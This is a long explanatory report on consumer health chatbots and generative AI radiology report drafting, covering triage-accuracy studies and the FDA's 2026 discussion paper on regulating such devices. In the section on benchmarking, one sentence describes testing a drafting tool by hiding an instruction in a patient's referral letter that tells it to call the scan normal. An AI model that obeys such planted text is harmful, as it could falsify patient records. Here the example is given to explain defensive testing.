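How device law applies to a product depends on its intended use, and the makers of general chatbots sell them for writing, coding and answering questions on almost any subject. But by January 2026, more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*.

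That announcement introduced a separate section of ChatGPT for health questions. Users can connect their medical records and wellness apps, and OpenAI suggests using it to understand recent test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance. The company states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", much as the makers of mole apps said about theirs.

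Some of what OpenAI has published suggests otherwise. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* reported that the marketing showed users asking how to relieve symptoms. OpenAI has also said the product is designed to judge "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Clinicians call that triage, and it affects whether and when a person gets care. Under US device law, the disclaimer alone does not determine the product's legal status. However, MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. The agency has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI.

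People use other companies' products in similar ways. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five were about the user's own symptoms or condition. Google has tested two specialized assistants on volunteers who consented to the research. One interviews people about their symptoms, and the other helps them prepare for an appointment (*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, 2026).

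Hua and colleagues also cite a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, which found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### The Oxford experiment

Chatbots do well in medical exams, but an exam question contains all the relevant facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people could get equally good answers from chatbots.

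Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine they were the patient. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

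| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in their final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

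The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

#### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss occurred because participants gave the chatbots incomplete information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out important facts in 16. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked for more detail, because patients often do not know which symptoms matter.

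More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

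Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by another AI. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results in each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about any safety test that relies on simulated patients, including Yao and colleagues' test of image explanations.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a frightening headache might describe it more fully or less coherently than a volunteer reading from a script. The experiment also ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models several times. This delay is common. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median randomized trial in the field tested a model released 21 months before the trial's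 publication. Half of the trials that named a model did not identify the version.

### When the AI asks the questions

A newer study suggests that better design can prevent much of the first kind of loss. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested a Google assistant on 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. In the other four, the AI interviewed the user before suggesting possible diagnoses, either working through the standard questions that medical students learn or choosing its own.

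Accuracy is the share of cases in which the AI's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the user later reported getting from a clinician. On average, accuracy was 27.6% higher in the versions that interviewed the user. It was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the AI's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also asked clinicians to suggest diagnoses from the same transcripts. When only one list was right, it was the AI's about 2.6 times as often as the clinician's. This is strong evidence that the software can reason well from what patients type, particularly as it used Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model by the end of the study. But it does not show that the AI would outperform a doctor in a consultation, because the clinicians could not examine the patient or ask questions. Participants also reported their own diagnoses, and only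 1,228 had one to report.

Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list of five possible conditions but did not measure what users understood or did next. In the Oxford experiment, the models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, and participants repeated a relevant condition in about a third. Interviewing the user helps the AI reach the right answer, but the user still has to recognize it among the five and decide whether to see a doctor.

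### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

A chatbot doing triage can tell someone with an emergency to wait, or send someone with a cold to a clinic. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error.

The most widely reported test is of ChatGPT Health. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short cases and varied details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care. The table covers the cases with a single correct level.

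| Correct level of care | Right | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or within weeks | 76.9% and 93.0% | Not broken down here | Not broken down here |
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |

Most of the needless referrals were to a routine appointment, and none were to an emergency department. Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 involved a severe asthma attack and 5 involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, ChatGPT Health missed none.

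Its safeguards were also inconsistent. In one case, a patient described suicidal thoughts, and all 16 responses included a banner with crisis line details, but none did after the researchers added normal laboratory results to the case.

#### Does the 51.6% hold up?

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They suspected that the original instructions, which forced a choice of A, B, C or D and banned follow-up questions, had affected the result. On the four cases behind the 51.6% figure, the share of missed emergencies changed a great deal with the format:

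| Format | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 16.7% |
| Patient's own style of wording, answer as a letter | 20.8% |
| Patient's own style of wording, answer in prose | 50.0% |

In the prose format, the scorers classed the advice in every miss as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but much of it was more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. A doctor who reviewed two such answers considered them safe.

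The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health did show a real weakness with the asthma patient without test results, giving the case too little urgency in 15 of 16 responses. The newer models also did badly on that case in every format. However, the doctor who checked the replication did not agree that this patient clearly needed an emergency department. Neither group let the chatbot ask a question and receive an answer, which is how most people would use it.

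#### Results for newer models

CARE-Bench, the test by Hua and colleagues, reveals each case in stages. At each stage, the model should ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. The researchers used 269 stages from 123 cases to test 11 models, first with only the patient's words and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do.

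| Model, given only the patient's words | Urgent cases missed | Urgent care advised without need | Any professional care advised without need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% | 34.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% | 6.5% |

Gemini Pro rarely sent anyone to a doctor needlessly, but it missed nearly half of the urgent cases. With the extra instruction, GPT-5.5 missed fewer (9.8%), but the share of people it sent to a professional without need rose to 56.9%. The missed-case figures are based on only 51 urgent stages, and a limit on answer length may have disadvantaged models that put their main advice last.

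The most common fault was giving advice too soon. When the right step was to ask for more information, the 11 models did so only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with the extra instruction. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that newer GPT models are more likely to ask follow-up questions. That may be true compared with older models, but the researchers tested GPT-5.5 and used one of its answers to show the problem. The answer, to a question about dizziness, contained advice to sit down and sip water, more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and follow-up questions at the very end, where a dizzy person could easily miss them.

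Results were better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used 150 questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4.7% of its answers and overstated it in 5.3%. It understated the urgency of four of the 50 high-risk questions, compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Results also depended on the test, as the same version of ChatGPT missed about twice as large a share of serious cases in CARE-Bench. These models are about two years newer than those in the Oxford experiment, but their makers have since released stronger ones.

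### Uploaded scans

All of these tests used written descriptions, so they do not show how well a chatbot reads an image. Users can also upload an X-ray to current chatbots and ask what is wrong with it. Software that its maker intends for this purpose would be a medical device. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that it did not intend this use, because an X-ray is only one of many kinds of picture a user might upload. That argument is weaker for a product like ChatGPT Health, which its maker offers as a way to understand test results.

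ChatGPT missed about two in five cancers in Shah and Agarwal's skin-cancer test, but the test used an outdated model. In Yao and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 did well at marking scans, but it was given the radiologist's report. Neither result reliably shows how today's models would read an X-ray without a radiologist's report.

Even a model that reads images well would depend on the user to supply the right ones. A CT scan can contain hundreds of images, and a patient may upload a screenshot of just one. If a lung nodule appears only in other images, a chatbot can correctly find nothing abnormal in the screenshot and still miss the nodule. The eye-screening software IDx-DR gives no result without a full set of usable photographs, but nobody requires a general chatbot to make a similar check.

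A chatbot used as a second opinion could catch cancers that radiologists miss, but it would also flag many more healthy people. Suppose 1,000 people upload chest X-rays that a radiologist has reported as clear, and two of them have a visible cancer. A chatbot with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, which is generous given the evidence above, would probably flag both, along with about 100 people who are well. Doctors would have to reassure or retest everyone flagged, because the chatbot's answers wouldn't show which two had cancer.

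### The decline of disclaimers

Chatbots once commonly reminded users that they were not doctors, but Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported that such disclaimers had declined in AI models' answers to written medical questions and in their answers about medical images. The makers still include disclaimers in their terms, which a user who reads only the answers may never see. According to the fine print quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions*, the service is not "intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition".

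The loss of the old disclaimers matters less if they did little good. Like the disclaimers on mole apps, "I am not a doctor" doesn't help the user judge the particular answer. Specific warnings are more useful. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of prose answers told the patient what would make the situation more urgent, such as chest tightness that returns within four hours. These warnings can help people catch an error themselves if there are few enough to remember, but a chatbot can also list so many that the useful ones are hard to find, as in the dizziness answer.

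Removing a disclaimer is more harmful when the answer also sounds certain. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots asked to rate their confidence in their own advice rated it as high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 in which they had underestimated the urgency of an emergency.

### Is information for patients low-risk?

The first argument for treating chatbots as low-risk is access. They are available at night, when symptom questions to Copilot become more common, and to people who cannot get or afford an appointment. They can also make an appointment more productive. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, lists low-stakes uses that include translating jargon, summarizing test results, suggesting possible causes of symptoms and preparing questions for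 a visit. In most of these, the user already has a doctor who will make the decision, so a wrong answer is likely to come up in conversation with that doctor before it does harm.

That defence fails when people use the chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor, as many of those in the KFF poll did. Even "possible causes of symptoms" is low-stakes only if the person then seeks care when they should. The advice is also personal. Someone reading a leaflet on the signs of a heart attack has to compare their own symptoms with the list, while a chatbot that has seen their records can tell them their chest pain is probably a strained muscle.

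People may not follow a chatbot's health advice blindly. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. But most of the evidence was about people's intentions rather than their actions.

The expected-harm product from the first section can show how much this matters. Suppose one million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and 1% of them need urgent care. The chatbot makes errors at the same rates as GPT-5.5 in CARE-Bench when it was given only the patient's words, and no clinician checks the answers. Suppose also that 80% of those who need urgent care were already going to seek it, that half of that 80% would wait if they got a wrong answer, and that one in 20 needless warnings leads to an urgent visit.

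| Error | People exposed | Error rate | Nobody catches it | Someone acts on it | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case missed | 1,000,000 | 0.157% | 100% | 40% | 628 |
| Urgent care advised without need | 1,000,000 | 18.1% | 100% | 5% | 9,050 |

Each person who asks has about a 1 in 1,600 risk of delaying urgent care. If a fifth of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users ask about their own symptoms, as in the Copilot study, that is 46 million people. At the same rates, about 29,000 of them would delay urgent care each week, and more than 400,000 would make an urgent visit they did not need. These figures are probably too high, because CARE-Bench's cases are likely harder than everyday questions. At the 8% miss rate for high-risk breathing questions, about half as many people would delay care.

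In the same calculation, 10,000 people need urgent care, and the chatbot correctly advises 8,430 of them to get it. A fifth of those 8,430, or 1,686 people, were not planning to. If half of them change their minds, 843 people get care sooner. That is more than the 628 who are delayed because, as with the mole apps, the chatbot's sensitivity (84.3%) is higher than the share of people who would have sought care anyway (80%).

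The Oxford experiment gives mixed evidence on whether real users would benefit in this way. Its control group chose the right level of care less than half the time and tended to underestimate urgency, which leaves plenty of room for a chatbot to help, but the people who used one did no better. The benefit depends on users giving the right facts and understanding the answer, and the figure of 843 in the example is based on the assumption that they do both.

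None of the tests in this section measured harm to patients. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, another review, makes the same point about an experiment in which experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to incomplete questions to be correct. The result shows that the chatbot could mislead people, but not that anyone missed a diagnosis because of it. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow chatbot users and compare how soon they got care with how soon similar people got it without using a chatbot.

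Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do. A regulator could require this evaluation only for triage and exempt explanations of medical terms, but the two are hard to separate in a product that does both. A user can ask what "nodule" means and, in the next message, whether to keep an appointment for a follow-up scan.

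## AI that drafts radiology reports, and how the FDA may test it

Several companies are developing generative AI (AI that produces open-ended text or images) that drafts a report from a scan for a radiologist to correct and sign. The radiologist can check the draft against the image, which a patient asking a chatbot about a scan usually cannot do. But a draft may contain twenty separate statements, whereas regulators designed their usual tests for imaging software that answers one question.

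### From one finding to a whole report

A detection model checks an image for a fixed finding, such as a collapsed lung on an X-ray. Testers can mark each result right or wrong and calculate the model's sensitivity and specificity.

A report-drafting model turns the image into numbers that represent its features. It then produces the report one word or part of a word at a time, basing each on the image and the text so far. Developers train such models on past images paired with radiologists' reports. Harrison.ai's version also uses the patient's earlier images and reports, and their clinical history, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

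Suppose a model drafts a report that describes a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lung that has grown since March, notes no fluid around the lungs, and recommends a CT scan. The nodule might not exist, or the draft could give the wrong lung, size or growth. It could also leave out a broken rib. "No fluid around the lungs" is so common in radiology reports that a model may produce the phrase whatever the image shows. The CT recommendation could be wrong even if every finding is right.

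The more statements a report makes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a report makes 20 statements and each has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, only 82% of reports will be error-free. In practice, errors probably cluster in reports on difficult images, so more than 82% would be error-free, but the radiologist still has to check all 20 statements.

Scoring the text is difficult too, because two good radiologists will describe the same X-ray in different words. A test that counts matching words would give a high score to a draft that puts a fracture in the left sixth rib instead of the right, since only one word differs. Testers can instead list the findings in each report and compare the lists. This lets them calculate sensitivity and specificity again, but the lists can omit any doubt the radiologist expressed.

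Generative models can also give different answers to the same input. In background material for a 2024 advisory meeting, the FDA described non-generative models as "generally considered reproducible", even when nobody can fully explain their results. Running a generative model only once on each X-ray doesn't show whether a nodule reported in one draft would appear in the next.

Draft reports are also hard to test because a full report covers dozens of abnormalities, and some are rare. If an abnormality appears on one X-ray in 1,000, testers need about 100,000 routine X-rays to collect 100 examples of it. Small samples can also make the AI look safer than it is. If experts check 300 drafts and find no dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1%.

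### How accurate are the drafts?

According to figures published by Harrison.ai, radiologists in a pilot study who saw a draft finished their reports in 49% less time than those working unaided (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In the company's tests on 14 types of finding that call for action, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

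The second figure suggests that the software could be a useful second opinion, but it covers only the radiologist's mistakes. The announcement gives no matching figure for abnormalities that the drafts left out or invented. Suppose 1,000 patients have an important abnormality and a radiologist working alone would find 950 of them.

- The drafts include 63% of the 50 that the radiologist would miss. If the radiologist accepts all of these, 32 more patients get the right report.
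- Suppose the drafts also omit 10% of the 950 that the radiologist would have found, or 95. If the radiologist trusts the draft and overlooks a third of these, 32 patients get a worse report than before.

On these assumptions, the software does not improve accuracy overall. The result depends on how often the drafts omit something and how often radiologists notice the omission. Because of automation bias, the second rate is hard to predict from the software's accuracy alone.

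The time saved also has more than one possible explanation. Radiologists spend part of their time dictating and correcting text, and a draft could shorten that work without any loss of care. Or they might spend less time looking at the image. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by recording how long radiologists look at the image and by including some drafts with deliberate errors.

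### Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist

In Europe, software already reports on some X-rays without a radiologist reading them. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had a CE mark since 2022. It issues reports on chest X-rays that it rates as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

ChestLink works more independently than a drafting tool but is easier to test, because it only issues reports that an X-ray is normal. Testers can count how many of those X-rays are abnormal.

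The pooled sensitivity of 97.8% in the review by Vasilev and colleagues gives a rough idea of the risk. If a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays and 4,000 are abnormal, software with that sensitivity would clear 88 of them as normal. Some of those abnormalities would be trivial, but nobody would look at the films again unless the patient came back.

A maker can reduce that number by having the software clear only the X-rays it rates as almost certainly normal. If this cuts the 88 misses to 9 but the software then clears only a quarter of the 6,000 normal films, radiologists would still have to read about 8,500 of the 10,000. Software that is cautious enough to work alone may therefore save less time than software that drafts every report for a radiologist to check.

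### Breakthrough designation is not authorization

The FDA has granted breakthrough designation to several generative AI products for medical images. MedTech Dive reports that Aidoc and a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners are each developing features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. Another product, from Modella AI, analyses pathology images and clinical data. Harrison.ai announced a designation for its drafting software in late November 2026.

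The designation is for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. It gives the maker more contact with the FDA during development and priority when the agency reviews the application. The maker must still show that the device is safe and effective, and get FDA authorization before marketing it. Harrison.ai says that only 16% of devices with the designation have received authorization, although it has obtained clearance for two of its own four. The remaining 84% have not all failed, because companies are still developing many of them.

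In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI. Harrison.ai's drafting software was still for investigational use only when the company announced its designation two months later.

Two FDA clearances do not necessarily contradict the spokesperson, though they may seem to. One, also in September, was for a detection tool built on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model does not have to generate text. If the finished product only flags findings on a scan, testers can evaluate it the same way as other detection software.

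The other is harder to explain. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare FDA applications, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that software from UpDoc received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025. UpDoc uses AI to follow up patients between appointments. According to Innolitics, its software uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol governs the medical task. Perhaps the department counts a device as generative only if the AI itself generates the medical output. It did not define the term, so its statement does not rule out language models inside authorized devices.

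### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not draft or final guidance. The FDA states that it is not proposing policy changes or telling companies what evidence to submit, and that the paper does not address whether its ideas would require new legal powers.

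Companies may wait a long time for firm rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many had expected draft guidance by now. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance documents came years later. Until then, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products.

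#### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests assessing each function of a generative AI device on two axes. One is what the function does, from least to most independent:

1. It gives non-directive information, such as a person's risk of future heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as telling someone to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
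4. It takes action by itself.

The other axis is how severe the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output. In the FDA examples that Innolitics lists, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

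*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm, the two parts of risk in the international standard for medical devices. In the expected-harm product used earlier, the first axis roughly covers the chance that nobody catches an error and the chance that someone acts on it, and the second covers severity. Testing would supply the error rate. Neither axis includes the number of users, so a chatbot with millions of users could occupy the same position as one with a few hundred.

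The table places three kinds of output on the axes. The position of the emergency advice follows the FDA's example, and the other two positions are inferences.

| Output | How directive or independent | How severe an error could be |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report that a radiologist edits and signs | Information for a specialist, but action-directing if it recommends a scan or biopsy | Severe if it omits a cancer |
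| Plain-language explanation of a finished report | Non-directive while it keeps to the report | Usually limited, but severe if it removes a doubt about cancer |
| Advice on whether to seek emergency care | Action-directing | Severe if it tells someone having a heart attack to wait |

A draft report could also count as action under supervision, since the software writes part of the patient's record and the radiologist approves it. If a hospital let the software issue the report without a radiologist, the function would move to the most independent end of the first axis, though the harm from a missed cancer would be no greater. The framework applies only to medical devices, so it may not cover a plain-language explanation.

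#### Why patients may be at greater risk

The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than the same functions for professionals. A radiologist who reads "no fracture" in a draft can check the image, but most patients cannot judge whether the answer is right. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that this distinction resembles the existing exemption for decision support software, which requires that a professional can review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA raises a similar question about general doctors who use software in a specialist's field.

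According to Innolitics, the FDA might place patient-facing functions higher on the axis for consequences. This is slightly odd, because a missed cancer is equally serious whoever reads the answer. The chance that someone notices the mistake does depend on the reader, and a regulator who recorded that chance separately could give credit to a product that sends its answers to a nurse first.

#### How a conversation becomes advice

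Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive.

Suppose a patient asks an app what a lung nodule is and gets a definition. The patient then asks whether 7 mm is large, and the app replies that most nodules of that size are harmless. Finally, the patient mentions a holiday that clashes with the follow-up scan, and the app replies that a short delay rarely makes a difference. Each answer could pass as general information, but together they amount to advice to postpone the scan, given without collecting information about the patient's other risk factors.

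A tester who scored the three answers separately could miss this. The FDA therefore suggests assessing how a conversation would realistically develop. In letters to Congress described by Medical Economics, the American Medical Association (AMA) raised the same concern about chatbots and mental health, warning that a casual conversation can turn into something close to therapy within one session. It also argued that a disclaimer should not exempt such a product from review.

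### Testing software like a trainee doctor

Nobody can test a generative model, or a doctor, on every possible question and answer. Doctors instead take exams, work under supervision and have further checks during their careers. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach, which would begin with standard tests away from patients (benchmarking) and continue with tests in real or realistic care.

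Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover. The FDA would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk.

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Timely warnings, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to users who push it into other tasks, without refusing proper requests |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
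| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
| Handling numbers | Correct doses and unit conversions, and attention to implausible values |
| Communication | Clear language and empathy, without pressure or encouragement to over-rely on the device |
| Consistency | Stable results over repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
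| Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Multi-step tasks | Safe planning, detection of tool errors, and human approval before irreversible steps |

Testers could give a report-drafting tool the same X-ray of a nodule ten times and count how many drafts mention the nodule. They could also check whether the draft expresses uncertainty about cancer when the evidence is unclear. To test scope, they might hide an instruction in the patient's referral letter telling the model to describe the scan as normal. Developers call this prompt injection, a risk for any tool that reads text from outside sources.

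The tests would apply to the finished product, not only to the foundation model inside it. Two companies can build on the same model but give it different instructions, records and safeguards, so one product may be safe and the other unsafe. Covington stresses that each device maker would have to evaluate its own product.

#### Who marks the answers?

Companies would fix the scope, scoring rules and pass marks in advance, as IDx did for its eye-screening trial. The experts who score the answers would be independent of the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA might also accept scoring by another AI that meets the same standard of independence, which would make large tests much cheaper. But in Yao and colleagues' test of image explanations, the AI judge agreed with radiologists somewhat less often than the radiologists agreed with each other, so human experts would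 still need to check a sample of its scores.

Public test sets have their own weaknesses. A foundation model may have been trained on the images and answers, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. Once most models score close to 100%, the test no longer separates good products from better ones. The cases may also differ from those a hospital treats.

Testing also requires a standard for what counts as good enough, even if the test set is perfect. When an answer has no single correct form, the FDA suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the performance of a "median clinician". These standards could lead to different decisions. If a typical radiologist misses 5% of important findings and the panel misses 1%, a tool that misses 4% meets the median-clinician standard but not the panel standard. Neither comparison quite suits a tool that works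 alongside a radiologist, because its value depends on finding what that radiologist would miss.

#### Five ways to confirm the results in care

The FDA suggests five forms of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The device processes records and images from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment.** It runs on current patients, but clinicians don't see its output.
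3. **Standardized patients.** Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. **Prospective study.** Researchers follow patients while clinicians or patients use the device, sometimes in a randomized trial.

A company would not necessarily need a prospective study. The choice of study would depend on the device's risk. The FDA asks how companies should justify that choice and how many cases they should include.

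Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment could show how often drafted reports are wrong, but not whether radiologists catch the errors, because no radiologist relies on the draft during the test. Computer-aided detection for mammograms did well in tests but fell short of expectations in ordinary practice.

Actors are more useful for testing a symptom chatbot than for testing a drafting tool, but they may describe their symptoms too well. Volunteers in the Oxford experiment left out important facts, which an actor with a prepared case might not do. For a product that patients use alone, a study of ordinary patients would be much stronger evidence, though it would take longer and put more people at risk if the product were unsafe.

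### Less certainty before sale, more checks afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device if the maker monitors it closely once it is in use. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. Other AI systems might do some of this monitoring, but they would need testing too.

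Innolitics, which would benefit from such work, calls the idea the most important in the paper. A study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, and a small company can go bankrupt paying for it before earning anything. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted, and it also suits products whose behaviour can change when another company updates the foundation model.

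Monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose a tool drafts a million reports a year, 0.5% of the signed reports contain a serious error, and independent clinicians review 1% of them. They check about 190 reports a week and find roughly one serious error. If an update doubles the error rate, they find about two a week. They would need around two months to have a good chance of distinguishing the increase from random variation, and in that time hospitals would issue about 800 extra reports with serious errors. Repeating the benchmarks right after the update could reveal the problem sooner, but only if the test cases include that type of error.

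Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for early evidence when errors are frequent, quickly noticed and reversible. If a draft report puts a fracture in the wrong arm, someone will probably notice within days. A missed lung cancer may go undiscovered for a year or more, and reviewers looking at the same faint shadow could miss it too.

The FDA is trying a version of this exchange. MedTech Dive reports that a pilot called TEMPO exempts some digital health companies from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. Lenz is more doubtful that the agency will go further. The FDA said in earlier guidance that data gathered after sale could fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She adds that the monitoring proposals may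 require new legal authority.

A device maker may also know little about how another company trained the foundation model its product uses, or when that model will be updated. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including known weaknesses, results for different groups of patients and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that their products are safe. The agency concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. A device maker large enough to insist might do better to require advance notice of updates in its contract with the developer.

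### Objections to the FDA's ideas

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with a wide range of advice, according to *GenAI*, a publication of RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Well before the paper, the device industry group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

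#### Unclear boundaries

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but objects that the FDA has not explained how to place a product on them. The difference between giving information and directing action is not obvious, so two companies could describe similar products differently. The Chamber asks for clear criteria and worked examples. It also warns that sharp lines between categories would encourage makers to design products around those lines rather than the actual risk.

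Covington notes that the paper leaves more basic questions open: which generative AI functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and how the grid relates to the existing classes I, II and III. The Chamber would prefer the axes to guide only risk management and evidence, leaving classification to existing law. That would avoid a second classification system but leave the hardest question about chatbots unanswered.

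#### Are patient-facing products riskier?

The Chamber opposes any presumption that a product is riskier because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that prepares information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It argues that the FDA should consider who reviews the output before anyone acts on it.

The comparison is fair, but it depends on the appointment taking place, so a maker who relies on a later appointment as a safeguard should have to show that users go to it. The Chamber also wants the FDA to count harm from needless advice to seek care as well as from advice that comes too late, a point the FDA had already raised in its paper.

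#### The meaning of competence

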